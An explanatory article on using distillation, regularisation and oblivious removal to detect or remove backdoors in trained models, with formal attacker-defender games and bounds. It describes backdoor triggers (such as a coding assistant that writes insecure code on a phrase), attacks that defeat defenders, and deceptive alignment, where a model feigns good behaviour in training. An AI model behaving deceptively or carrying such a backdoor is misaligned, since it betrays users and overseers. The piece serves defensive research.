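# Distillation and regularisation as defences against hidden behaviour in trained models

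## What hidden behaviour is, and what distillation and regularisation do to a model

Hidden behaviour is behaviour that a trained model shows only on inputs that are rare or absent in its training and testing. Training on examples, not a programmer, sets the model's weights (its internal numbers), so nobody can tell from the code what it will do in every case. Developers judge it by testing it on a sample of inputs. A language model, which continues or answers a piece of text called a prompt, can receive far more prompts than anyone could try. If it behaves badly on only a handful of them, an ordinary test will probably miss the bad behaviour.

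Distillation and regularisation take few resources and might help against hidden behaviour. Distillation trains a fresh model to imitate the suspect one. Regularisation pushes a model towards simpler, smoother or more typical solutions. Engineers developed both for other purposes, mainly to make models smaller or more accurate, and it is an open question how well either works against behaviour that nobody has found.

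### Backdoors and deceptive alignment

Suppose a company downloads a coding assistant. When asked for a login page, it writes one that properly checks what the user types. But someone tampered with the model before the company downloaded it, so whenever a request contains a certain phrase, the model writes code with a security hole. The tampering is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. The example is realistic. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) lists malicious code among the behaviours that backdoors can induce in language models, and includes code injection among the attacks used to test its defence.

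Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give an exact definition. Write f for the original model, f\* for the backdoored one and x\* for the trigger. The backdoor is valid at level ε if

P( f\*(x) ≠ f(x) ) ≤ ε for an ordinary input x, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).

Under this definition, the two models differ on the trigger and on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs (the disagreement rate). The definition covers functions that output 0 or 1. It extends to a language model if one reads the output one bit at a time, as the Alignment Research Center suggests in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post to its paper.

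A trigger can be a fixed phrase. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, also count the topic of a prompt, or a mention of events later than the model's training data, as triggers. The behaviour can be a fixed reply, a slant in otherwise normal answers, or compliance with requests that the model would usually refuse. Researchers who know the trigger measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the behaviour appears.

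Some hidden behaviour arises without anyone planting it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sums up several years of research on backdoors, or "trojans", by a United States intelligence community programme. It describes "natural" trojans that models pick up from shortcuts in their data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like planted ones.

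Deceptive alignment, a more worrying case of behaviour that nobody plants, is the possibility that a model behaves well in training in order to act differently later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates it with a thought experiment about a robot on a small grid. The designers want the robot to reach corner A, but it has learned to pursue corner B. It will run five times, and the designers can change its objective only after the first run or the second. If it goes to B at once, they change its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, they leave it alone, and it reaches B in the remaining three runs. A robot that understood these rules would therefore pretend to pursue A for the first two runs. The paper gives three conditions for such deception: the model's objective must extend beyond the next correction, the model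 must understand what its training selects for, and it must expect the threat of correction to end. It presented deceptive alignment as a hypothesis about future systems.

The Alignment Research Center treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor. A model that is always safe corresponds to the original model, the deceptive model corresponds to the backdoored one, and the trigger is any clue that training is over. The comparison is useful because in both cases the two models behave alike on ordinary inputs and differently on rare ones. The main difference is that deceptive alignment has no attacker, so applying a theorem about backdoors to it requires modelling ordinary training as an adversary, which may be far too pessimistic. The comparison can also be too optimistic, because the trigger is random in the Center's formal model, whereas a deceptive model would decide by its own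 reasoning when to change its behaviour.

### Distillation

In distillation, the existing model is the teacher and the new one is the student. The distillation set consists of the inputs the student trains on and the teacher's outputs for them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method and gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to compress a large model, or the combined predictions of several models, into one small enough to run with little compute.

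Their main idea was to copy the teacher's probabilities as well as its final answers. In an example from a recent review by Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, a teacher looks at a picture of a cat and gives 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. The label "cat" alone would not tell the student that this cat looks rather like a fox. The usual loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

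L = (error on the true label) + λ × KL(teacher ‖ student),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all answers of p × log(p/q), with p the teacher's probability and q the student's. It is zero only when the two agree completely. A student that gave 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 in the cat example would choose the right animal with more confidence than its teacher, and would still incur a divergence of about 0.16. Hinton and colleagues also raised the "temperature", which means dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, so that very small probabilities grow large enough to affect training.

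A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Token-level distillation adds up the divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities over all the steps. It needs the teacher's probabilities, which a company that sells access to a model may not provide. Another method, which goes back to *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), trains the student on answers the teacher has written. *StatLLaMA* (2026) used this method because it needs only the teacher's text and so works through a paid interface. The student gets less information per prompt this way, because it sees the teacher's answer but not which other answers were also likely.

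### Regularisation

The textbook form of regularisation is

total loss = training loss + λ × penalty.

The training loss measures how badly the model fits its examples, the penalty measures some kind of complexity, and the number λ sets the exchange rate between them. At λ = 0 training is unchanged. As λ rises, the model gives up some accuracy on its examples in return for a lower penalty. Four kinds matter here:

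- Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so that a large weight has to earn its place.
- Pruning deletes weights or whole units that seem to do little on ordinary inputs.
- Added noise disturbs inputs, weights or units at random during training, so that the model cannot depend on one fragile detail.
- Smoothness penalties charge the model when a small change of input produces a large change of output.

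Pruning and noise add no explicit penalty term, but they have a similar effect. *Patronus* (2025) mentions one existing backdoor defence that continues a model's training under a regulariser to suppress suspicious weights, and another that prunes attention heads, the components with which a language model relates one word to another. Defenders hope that an exception for a rare phrase takes up extra weights, or a dedicated unit, which the model does not need to keep for ordinary inputs. However, *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes weight regularisation as a usually very coarse way of selecting for what goes on inside a model.

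Distillation is a kind of regularisation, and Fang and colleagues read the formula above that way, with the divergence from the teacher as the penalty. In one of Hinton and colleagues' experiments, on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained normally and 74 when its only regulariser was matching the teacher, which made 67. This works well when the teacher is sound, but a defender with a suspect teacher has the harder task of producing a student that matches it on ordinary inputs but not on triggers.

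### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Claims that a method "works against backdoors" can refer to any of three jobs.

The most ambitious form of detection is to examine a model, without a particular input to check, and decide whether it has a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no such detector can be complete, because cryptographers have shown how backdoors can in principle be made undetectable.

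Runtime detection is a less demanding task, in which the defender has the model and one new input and must decide whether that input is a trigger. Christiano and colleagues chose to study it because of the impossibility results for whole models. The defender can run the input through both the model and a distilled copy, and raise an alarm if their outputs differ. The defender can strengthen this test by ensembling, training several distilled copies on separate samples and taking their majority vote.

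Removal means producing a model that no longer has the behaviour. Kim and colleagues require the repaired model to answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and to answer ordinary prompts as before. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding out whether there was one. Kim and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0% on code injection after editing the model's weights, but their method does not detect the backdoor. It relies on somebody having already identified the trigger.

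A defence that succeeds at one job may therefore fail at the others. A runtime alarm leaves the backdoor in place, and a removal method may leave the owner unsure whether it did anything. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists spotting triggered inputs, removing the backdoor and keeping ordinary performance as separate goals. Reese and colleagues report that the removal methods tried in TrojAI reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be certain the model is clean and complete removal remains unsolved.

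### How often a trigger turns up in the distillation set

Whether a student can copy a backdoor directly depends first on whether any trigger gets into the distillation set. If a trigger occurs in a share p of ordinary prompts, and the defender draws n prompts independently, the expected number of triggers is n × p and the chance of drawing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). For 100,000 prompts this gives:

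| Frequency of the trigger | Expected number in the set | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | about 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | about 90% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.01 | about 99% |

Encountering the trigger during testing helps a defender because it exposes the bad answer, but encountering it during distillation does harm. The teacher answers the triggered prompt badly, the bad answer goes into the distillation set, and training pushes the student to reproduce it. Even ten such examples among 100,000 may not be negligible, since Kim and colleagues note that attackers need relatively few examples to implant a backdoor. A larger distillation set makes the student a better copy of the teacher, but it is also more likely to contain the trigger. With three million prompts, a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million has about a 95% chance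 of appearing at least once.

Real triggers can be very rare. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a backdoored model without giving it a prompt. The trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one text, a question about a Harry Potter title, came near the subject, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The sample is too small to tell whether the trigger appears once in a thousand texts or once in a billion, but it shows how little random sampling may turn up. A secret password chosen by an attacker could be even rarer.

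When the distillation set contains no trigger, a student with the backdoor and a student without it can have exactly the same loss. How the student behaves on a trigger then depends on how it generalises to inputs outside that set.

A student can learn a behaviour that its distillation set leaves out. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the distillation set in their digit experiment, yet the student misclassified only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After they adjusted a single number, the student's built-in bias against answering "3", it misclassified only 14 and so recognised 98.6% of the threes. The likely reason is that the teacher's probabilities for other digits contain information about threes, since some 2s look more like a 3 than others do. An arbitrary phrase in a coding request may have no such relation to ordinary requests, so the experiment does not show that backdoors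 pass to students in the same way.

### Worst case and typical case

A worst-case guarantee holds for every model and every attacker within its stated conditions, including an attacker who knows the defence. Typical-case evidence comes from trying a defence on models that people have built and counting how often it succeeds. Hilton (2024) similarly argues in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current training methods are good at improving average performance on familiar inputs but give no strong guarantee about the worst case. A defence that succeeded in fifty experiments may still fail against the next attacker. Even if some backdoor provably defeats every efficient defence, such backdoors may be rare.

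Researchers disagree about how well distillation and regularisation defend against hidden behaviour. Some stress a theorem that regularised copies expose a backdoor if the disagreement rate ε is small compared with 1/d and the defender has unlimited computing power. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way, which governs how many examples learning needs. Others stress that no efficient method can succeed in the worst case, because an attacker can use obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but nobody can feasibly work out how. A third group expects these methods to help often in practice, despite the worst case, and uses experiments to find out when they do.

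## The case that a regularised copy exposes a backdoor

The optimistic view of distillation is based on a theorem that Christiano and colleagues presented at a theoretical computer science conference in 2025. According to the theorem, regularised copies expose a backdoor when ε is small compared with 1/d. The proof uses an ensemble of distilled copies, each trained on a deliberately small sample. If ε is larger, an attacker can make every defender fail a noticeable share of the time.

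### The game between attacker and defender

The theorem is about a game with exact rules. Every function in it takes a string of n bits and outputs 0 or 1. Both players know the class F of functions from which the attacker may choose, which could be all the functions that a network of a certain design can compute. The game goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks an original function f from F and a distribution D, which fixes how often each input occurs.
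2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x\*, picks a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\* and on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f\* with the trigger x\*. The defender must say which pair it is.

Here f′ and x′ are whichever function and input the defender receives. The defender has a full description of f′, knows ε, and can draw any number of random inputs from D and see the value of f′ on each. The class F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so the definition is useful only when 1 − δ is above 1/2.

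The coding assistant's output can be reduced to one bit, which is 1 if the code it writes is safe and 0 if the code has a security hole. The attacker starts with a sound assistant. A customer request is then chosen at random, and the attacker alters the assistant so that it mishandles this request and almost no others. The defender sees one request and one version of the assistant, and has to decide whether the request is the chosen one and the assistant is the altered one.

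A defender who could work out f(x′), the original function's answer to the input at hand, would always win by comparing it with f′(x′). The two answers match if the pair is innocent and differ if it is not. Conversely, a defender who detects a trigger can recover f(x′), because with only two possible outputs it must be the opposite of f′(x′). Christiano and colleagues also suggest a version of the game for numerical outputs, but they prove the theorem only for functions that output 0 or 1.

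The rules let the attacker choose the distribution, which makes defence harder, but the trigger is drawn at random, which makes it easier, as *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) points out. That paper studies a related game in which the distribution is fixed and the attacker chooses the inputs, so results about one game do not automatically carry over to the other.

### Why the order of the choices matters

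If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input where the functions differ. Nothing would then distinguish the original function from the tampered one. Drawing the trigger at random breaks this symmetry, but only if the draw happens after the attacker has committed to f.

Christiano and colleagues show this with a simple class of functions, each of which outputs 1 on exactly one string and 0 on all others. With 20-bit strings, there are 1,048,576 inputs, all equally likely under D, and as many functions. The VC dimension is only 1, because no function outputs 1 on two different inputs, so no pair of inputs can receive every possible labelling.

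Suppose the attacker breaks the order and sees x\* before choosing f. The attacker makes f output 1 only on x\*, and f\* output 1 only on another random string b. The functions differ on just these two strings out of about a million, so ε can be tiny. A defender who receives f\* and x\* sees a function that outputs 1 on a single random string, and an unrelated random input on which it outputs 0. A defender who receives f and an ordinary input sees almost exactly the same thing, and a small adjustment for the rare case in which the two strings coincide makes the match exact. No method can then distinguish the two cases better than guessing, however much computing power it has. In effect, the attacker has treated the function with the exception at x\* as the original and produced f\* by removing that exception.

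In the proper order, the attacker commits to a function f that outputs 1 on some string a before x\* is drawn, so x\* is almost certainly not a. Since f outputs 0 on x\*, the backdoored function f′ must output 1 there, and only one function in the class does so. The defender can flag any input on which f′ outputs 1. This rule gives a false alarm on an ordinary pair with a probability of one in 1,048,576, and it misses the trigger only if x\* equals a, which is just as unlikely. The class, the distribution and the disagreement rate are practically the same in both versions, so the change in order alone makes detection almost certain instead of hopeless.

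### Theorem 4.1 and the defence behind it

The main result, Theorem 4.1, gives the best confidence that any defender can reach for a class of VC dimension d:

best confidence = max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(dε) )

The symbol Θ means "proportional to, up to constant factors" as d grows. The defender's unavoidable error therefore grows in proportion to dε until the defender does no better than guessing. The confidence approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

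The Alignment Research Center calls the defence that achieves this "distillation plus ensembling". The defender wants to know f(x′) but holds a function f′, which may be f\* instead of f. Since f and f\* differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, f′ nearly always gives a random input the same label as f would. The defender can therefore label random inputs with f′ and learn from them what f would probably output on x′.

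For the learning step the proof uses a method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. After seeing m − 1 labelled examples, it predicts the label of one more random input with an error rate of at most d/m. This holds for every class of VC dimension d and every distribution. The defence then has four steps:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs from D and label them with f′.
2. Predict the label of x′ from those examples alone.
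3. Repeat both steps r times, with fresh inputs each time.
4. Flag x′ as a trigger if more than half of the r predictions differ from f′(x′), and accept it otherwise.

The first two steps are distillation, with f′ as the teacher, and the other two are ensembling. Although the rules give the defender a full description of f′, this defence uses only its outputs, so someone who can query a model but not inspect its weights could also use it.

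When the defender has f\* and the trigger, a single vote can go wrong in two ways. The sample may be contaminated, meaning that f\* differs from f on at least one of the m − 1 inputs, so the student trains on a bad label. Or the sample may be clean, but the student may still mispredict f(x\*). The probability of contamination is at most (m − 1)ε and the learning error is at most d/m, so a larger sample raises the first bound and lowers the second.

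The proof deals with contamination by keeping each sample small and taking many votes. It sets m just above 1/(5ε), so that contamination spoils at most one vote in five on average. A single student would be a poor alarm at that rate, but the students use independent samples, so with many votes the spoilt share stays close to its average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how likely an average of independent trials is to stray far from its expected value, the probability that a quarter or more of the r votes are contaminated is at most e^(−r/200). This is about 0.7% with 1,000 votes and below 0.005% with 2,000.

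Voting helps less with learning error. An error rate of 0.5% could mean that each student has a small independent risk of failing on any input, which a vote would nearly eliminate, or that all the students fail on the same 0.5% of inputs, which extra votes would not fix. The proof therefore uses Markov's inequality, which does not require independence. If a share d/m of the votes is wrong on average, the probability that at least a quarter are wrong is at most 4d/m. When contamination and learning error each spoil less than a quarter of the votes, fewer than half are wrong in total, and the defender flags the trigger.

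On an ordinary pair the defender holds f itself, so contamination cannot occur. A false alarm then requires learning error to make more than half of the votes wrong, which by the same inequality has probability at most 2d/m. The coin toss makes the two pairs equally likely, so the overall error is at most 3d/m, the average of 2d/m and 4d/m, plus a contamination term. The defender can make this term as small as desired by adding votes.

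Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is 10⁻⁶. Then m is about 200,000 and each student has a learning error of at most 0.5%. The defender raises a false alarm on at most 1% of ordinary inputs and misses at most about 2% of triggers, so the bound on the overall error is about 1.5%. With 2,000 students, the defender needs 400 million labelled inputs. Pooling these inputs to train one large student would be a mistake, because the pool could contain about 400 inputs with backdoored labels, and a good learner might reproduce the backdoor from them.

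With the same d and an ε of 10⁻⁴, m falls to about 2,000. The learning error may now be as high as 50%, and the bound on the overall error is 150%, which is vacuous. The defence works only if d is much smaller than 1/ε, because the sample has to be much larger than d for the student to learn the original function and smaller than 1/ε for the student to miss the exceptions. Christiano and colleagues describe this as a kind of regularisation. When ε is small compared with 1/d, the attacker has to choose a very strange function, and the defender finds a more normal one close to it.

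The 1.5% figure applies to a game in which half of all inputs are triggers. In a deployed system, nearly all inputs would be ordinary. A 1% bound on the false alarm rate permits 10,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests, for perhaps one real trigger. A defender who had to investigate each alarm by hand would want a much smaller ε, or a quick way to handle flagged requests, such as refusing them.

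### The attack that no defender can beat

The other half of the theorem is an attack, which shows why the VC dimension is the right measure. A class of VC dimension d "shatters" some set of d inputs, meaning that it can label them in every possible way. The attacker sets aside one of these inputs, s, as a safe point. Each of the other d − 1 inputs gets probability ε, and s gets the rest. The attacker then picks f by labelling the other d − 1 inputs at random.

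If the trigger is one of those d − 1 inputs, the attacker flips only that input's label. Because the class shatters the set, it contains the resulting function, f\*. This function differs from f on a single input of probability ε, which the rules allow. The flipped label is still a random bit, and the other labels reveal nothing about it because they were chosen independently. The defender therefore cannot distinguish f\* with its trigger from f with an ordinary input, and can only guess.

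The defender does have an easy time at s, where the attacker has no valid backdoor. But with probability (d − 1)ε the input is one of the others, and the defender then loses half the time. No method can therefore win with probability above 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, provided that (d − 1)ε is at most 1. On the other side, the full proof guarantees the defender at least 1 − 15dε. For a class with d = 1,000 the two bounds work out as follows:

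| Disagreement rate ε | Sample size m | Confidence the defence guarantees | Confidence no defence can exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 200,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 20,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2,000 | 50% (guessing) | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 200 | 50% (guessing) | just over 50% |

The upper and lower bounds on the error differ by a factor of about 30. At a disagreement rate of 1 in 10,000, the proof is consistent with the best defender doing anything from no better than guessing to winning 95% of the time. The theorem establishes how the error scales, but someone with a particular model and ε might learn little from it.

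### What the proof owes to work on data poisoning

The voting argument comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training examples but has no access to the finished model. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who sees the training set and one test input, and can replace a share η of the examples to spoil the prediction on that input. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if some function in the learner's hypothesis class fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

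Their learner splits the n examples into roughly 7ηn blocks of about 1/(7η) examples each, trains one student on each block and takes a majority vote. The attacker can change only ηn examples, so it can spoil at most about one block in seven. With the same 1994 learner on each block, the error is at most 42dη. If d is 10 and the attacker controls one example in 10,000, this bound is 4.2%. Block size involves the same trade-off as m in the backdoor game, because small blocks produce weak students and large blocks leave so few students that the attacker can corrupt most of them.

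Christiano and colleagues could not apply this result directly, because their attacker replaces the whole function. With no limit on how many examples the attacker can change, there is no limit on how many students receive a bad label. Their defender instead draws fresh random samples after the attacker has finished, so their proof needs a probability bound where Hanneke and colleagues could count blocks.

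The poisoning results also show how much the guarantees depend on a perfect fit. In the backdoor game, the original function belongs to the class F, and the defender's learner works with that class. A student with the same design as its teacher satisfies this in principle, but a much smaller student may be unable to represent the original function. Hanneke and colleagues show that without a perfect fit, an attacker can force any deterministic learner to about twice the error of the best function in the class. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner that makes random choices can do better, with an error about √(dη) above that of the best function. No learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. If dη is 0.0001, √(dη) is 0.01, a hundred times larger. These theorems concern poisoned data and do not carry over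 directly to backdoored functions, but they give reason to doubt that distilling into a much smaller model keeps the full guarantee.

Randomness helps because a deterministic learner has to switch abruptly from one answer to the other. For example, a deterministic learner that predicts a coin toss from earlier tosses of a nearly fair coin changes its prediction at some count of heads. An attacker who can alter a few tosses can push the count to whichever side gives the wrong answer. The attacker gains much less from this if the learner chooses at random, with probabilities that change gradually with the count. Chornomaz and colleagues achieve this by picking a function at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the function's error on the data rises.

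### Sampling a function near the suspect one

Christiano and colleagues use the same kind of exponential weighting in a second defence, which involves no distillation. The defender draws a function h from the class with a probability proportional to

P(h) × exp( −m × |h − f′| ),

where |h − f′| is the disagreement rate between h and the suspect function. P(h) is a prior, a weight that the defender gives each function before looking at f′. Physicists know this kind of exponential weighting as a Boltzmann distribution. The defender flags the input x′ if h and f′ give different answers to it, and a single draw of h is enough.

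The number m controls how closely the draws cluster around f′. It plays much the same role as the earlier sample size, because a function that differs from f′ on a share q of inputs would match it on m random inputs with probability roughly e^(−mq). With m at one million, a function that differs from f′ on one input in a million keeps 37% of its prior weight, while one that differs on one input in 100,000 keeps less than 0.005%.

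For the defence to work, the draws must be accurate, meaning they usually give the same answers as f. They must also be insensitive to the trigger, meaning it makes little difference whether the distribution is centred on f or f\*.

Insensitivity holds because f and f\* are close. Moving the centre from f to f\* changes the disagreement rate between any h and the centre by at most ε. This changes the weight of h by a factor of at most e^(mε), and the total weight of all functions by at most the same factor. The probability of drawing any given h therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2mε). If the defender sets m to 1/ε, that factor is e², or about 7.4. The limit holds for every input, including a trigger that the attacker built f\* around.

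Accuracy depends on the trigger being random. Suppose that functions drawn from around f disagree with f on a small share of inputs on average. Since the trigger is a random input, a drawn function probably agrees with f on it. The attacker has a different f\* for each possible trigger, but these functions share a fixed total probability, so for a typical trigger, the functions that disagree with f on it have little probability. Centring the distribution on f\* rather than f can raise that probability by a factor of at most 7.4.

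The choice of m is again a compromise, because a larger m makes the draws more accurate but also more sensitive to the attacker's change. With m = 1/ε and a suitable prior, the error is at most proportional to dε × log(1/(dε)). The logarithm makes this bound slightly worse than the one in Theorem 4.1, adding a factor of about 7 when d is 1,000 and ε is 10⁻⁶. Christiano and colleagues show that this method of proof cannot remove the logarithm.

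Only some priors give the full guarantee. One comes from drawing m random inputs, choosing at random one of the labellings that functions in the class can give them, and taking any function with that labelling. With an arbitrary prior, the guarantee holds on average when the original function is drawn from that prior, but an attacker can choose a function some other way. The defender can partly check for this problem by measuring how often the drawn functions disagree with f′ on ordinary inputs. If mε is small, a low disagreement rate with f′ implies a low rate with f, because f′ is close to f.

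Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising for real backdoors than repeated distillation. It needs one draw instead of many students, and the defender might approximate that draw by adding random noise to the weights of f′, without training a model from scratch. They also hope that it could catch a backdoor already present in f, since the distribution hardly changes when its centre moves a little. None of this has been proved yet. The theorem measures distance by how often two functions give different answers, but the noise is applied to the weights, and a small change to the weights can alter many answers or none.

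### When the defence is fast enough to run

The defences so far assume unlimited computing power. Corollary 5.2 shows that if a class is efficiently learnable, it is efficiently defendable. "Efficiently" here means in time that grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³.

Learning here means probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard definition. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if some efficient algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class, under any distribution, and with high probability output a function that is nearly always right. The user can make the probability of failure and the permitted error rate as small as they like, but smaller values require more examples and more time.

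The proof replaces the slow learner in the original defence with such an algorithm. For a total error of at most δ, each student has an error rate of at most δ/6, and the number of votes r is just over 200 × log(1/δ). When δ is 1%, this requires 922 students. By the same inequalities as before, learning error then contributes at most 0.5% to the total error, and contamination contributes less than 0.5%.

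The guarantee applies only when ε is small enough. The learning algorithm needs a certain number of examples, and a sample of that size must usually be free of contamination. The definition of efficient defence therefore requires ε to be below the inverse of some polynomial in n and 1/δ. Some such condition is unavoidable, because the shattering attack works no matter how much computing time the defender has.

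The corollary does not hold in reverse. A class of 2ⁿ functions, each of which assigns a random bit to every input, is a counterexample. No efficient algorithm can learn this class, because a function's values on some inputs reveal nothing about its values on others. But the class is easy to defend, because any two of its functions almost certainly differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can find no valid f\*. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is somewhat contrived, but they also show that defence is faster than learning for small decision trees, a more natural class. For general circuits, they prove that efficient defence is impossible under cryptographic assumptions.

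### The limits of the result

The learner in the proof of Theorem 4.1 searches through the possible orientations of a very large graph, which takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a realistic model. The Alignment Research Center argues that such results are still useful, because a slow method may have a fast approximation that works well. Engineers already train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, rather than with an optimal learner. Theorem 4.1 assumes the 1994 learner's error bound, so experiments are needed to show whether an ordinary student trained by gradient descent is good enough.

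The numbers are also discouraging if taken literally. The Center puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a model with seven billion parameters, the guarantee would beat guessing only if each student trained on more than 42 billion labelled inputs and the backdoored model differed from the original on fewer than about one input in 210 billion. However, such bounds are known to be pessimistic for neural networks, which often learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires. A defence that relies on learning would benefit to the same extent.

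The requirement that ε be small may be easier to meet than it looks, at least for deceptive alignment. The Center reasons that if a deceptive model and a safe one differed on a share of inputs much larger than 1/d, ordinary training would often run into the differences and correct them. This assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the argument does not cover someone who tampers with a model after training. Even if ε is small, a real defender would have to guess its value to set the sample size, whereas the game reveals it. If the guess is too low, the samples will be so large that most of the students are contaminated, and if it is too high, the students will learn too little.

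The assumption that the trigger is random is a more serious limitation. The proof relies on this assumption to bound the learning error, because a student predicts f(x\*) well when x\* is an ordinary draw from the distribution on which the student trained. Attackers who could choose x\* could look for one of the few inputs on which nearly all students fail, or use an input from outside the distribution. For example, coding requests that contain a secret phrase are not typical of what customers send, so the error rate of d/m need not hold for them. A student distilled on ordinary requests might still ignore the phrase, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

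Distillation plus ensembling works by resampling until most students have avoided a randomly placed exception. The Alignment Research Center suspects that this exploits a flaw in the analogy with deceptive alignment, where the trigger would not be random. It adds that a student trained from scratch might become deceptive for the same reasons as its teacher. The Center therefore proposes studying games that restrain the attacker in other ways. One would let the attacker choose the trigger, subject to a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Another would limit how much computation the attacker can use, and a third would let the defender see the attacker's computation, much as a developer can observe a model's training.

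## Guarantees of removal when the intended behaviour is simple

A defender does not always need Theorem 4.1's assumption that the trigger is random. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2024 that a defender can remove a backdoor even if the attacker chose exactly which input to corrupt, provided the correct behaviour is close to a simple function. The suspect model can be arbitrarily complicated.

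The paper calls such a defence oblivious and compares it to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n (wrapping round at n, as a clock does at 12) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u, y − u, and the sum of those two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum, without the user needing to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

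### What counts as removing a backdoor

Suppose a tax office buys a model that flags suspicious filings, and the developer has secretly made it pass the filings of certain people. Many models would be equally accurate on average, and the developer has picked a malicious one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define a backdoor as a malicious choice among accurate models, and removal as replacing that choice with one the attacker cannot influence.

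In their definition, the true distribution of inputs and labels determines a "canonical" distribution of clean models, before anyone looks at the suspect one. For every suspect model with an error of at most ε₀, the defender's output must meet two conditions, except with a negligible probability:

- Its error is at most ε₁.
- It is practically the same as a random draw from the canonical distribution.

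Two attackers who supply different models would therefore get almost the same result. For models with numerical outputs, a weaker version requires each answer to be within a distance δ of a fixed canonical function's answer.

Global mitigation produces a clean model, while local mitigation produces a clean answer for a single input. Local mitigation can require far fewer labelled examples, which matters because a defender with enough correctly labelled examples could discard the suspect model and train a new one. The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy with roughly 1/ε₀² labelled examples, but usually has to assume that the task is simple.

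### Global mitigation with Fourier coefficients

The global method applies to functions that take n bits and output one bit, with each bit written as +1 or −1. For any set S of input positions, let χ_S(x) be the product of the bits in those positions. The Fourier coefficient of f at S is the average of f(x) × χ_S(x) over all inputs. It is 1 if f always equals that product, −1 if f is always its opposite, and 0 if f agrees with it exactly half the time. Together, the 2ⁿ coefficients determine the function:

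f(x) = the sum, over all sets S, of (coefficient at S) × χ_S(x).

If +1 means "true", the AND of the first two bits is −1/2 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 + x₁x₂/2. It has four coefficients of size 1/2, and all the others are zero.

Suppose a model takes 20 bits and should output the AND of the first two. An attacker flips its output on 1% of the 1,048,576 inputs. Each flip changes one term of the average by 2, so no coefficient moves by more than 0.02. The four large coefficients still have a size of at least 0.48, and the rest are at most 0.02. The defender keeps only the coefficients larger than 0.1 in size and adds up their terms. The sum is within 0.08 of the correct value of +1 or −1, so its sign is right on every input, including those the attacker flipped.

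The paper's algorithm differs from the illustration in two ways. First, it uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the large coefficients by querying the model, because calculating all 2ⁿ coefficients would take far too long for large n. Goldreich–Levin sorts the sets into groups, estimates each group's total squared weight and discards those with little weight. Second, the defender uses the suspect model only to list the large coefficients, and estimates their values from correctly labelled examples. In the illustration, the values came from the suspect model, so the attacker could still shift them slightly.

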